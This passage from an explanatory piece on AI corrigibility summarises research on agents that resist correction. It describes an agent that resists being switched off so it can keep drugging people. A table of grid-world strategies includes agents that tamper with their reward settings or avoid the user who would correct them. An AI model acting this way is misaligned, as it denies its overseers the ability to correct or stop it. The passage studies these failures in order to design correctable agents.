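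Soares and colleagues show how badly a fixed rule can go wrong. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain what satisfies people, so it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it will still resist when the programmers try to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. The programmers object to the rule itself, and the agent uses what they say only to apply the rule.

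Everitt and colleagues compare ways of handling such corrections in a small grid. The agent is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes her, and the agent can also change its reward settings by stepping on certain tiles. The table gives the best strategy for each kind of agent.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
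|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function, and allows for later changes to its behavior | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function, and plans as if it would never change | neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds after the correction |
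| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what she wants | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Serves what the user would have set under a safe default | predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row avoids the user because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. The agent in the third row doesn't take that effect into account, so it has no reason to avoid her. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it. They also cite analyses suggesting that training with Q-learning may naturally produce the third-row agent, while training with some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may produce the second-row agent.

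They also propose a compromise in which the agent learns about the person's goal through an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if people will never change that process. The agent can ask questions and prepare for several possible answers, and it has no reason to prevent people from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that follows the reward function they enter.

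Under this design, the shopping agent would treat the woman's answers as evidence and accept a new rule if she writes one. The drawback is similar to that of value-change indifference. The agent doesn't prepare for a new rule or protect her ability to write one, so it might still sign the year's contract for cheap eggs. People would have to protect that ability themselves, for example by forbidding long contracts.

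Designers could also keep each task short and change the rule only between tasks. If the agent's score covers one week's shopping and the woman can revise the rule only on Sundays, the agent gains nothing by influencing next week's rule. But it also has no reason to ask a question on Saturday if the answer won't be useful until Monday.
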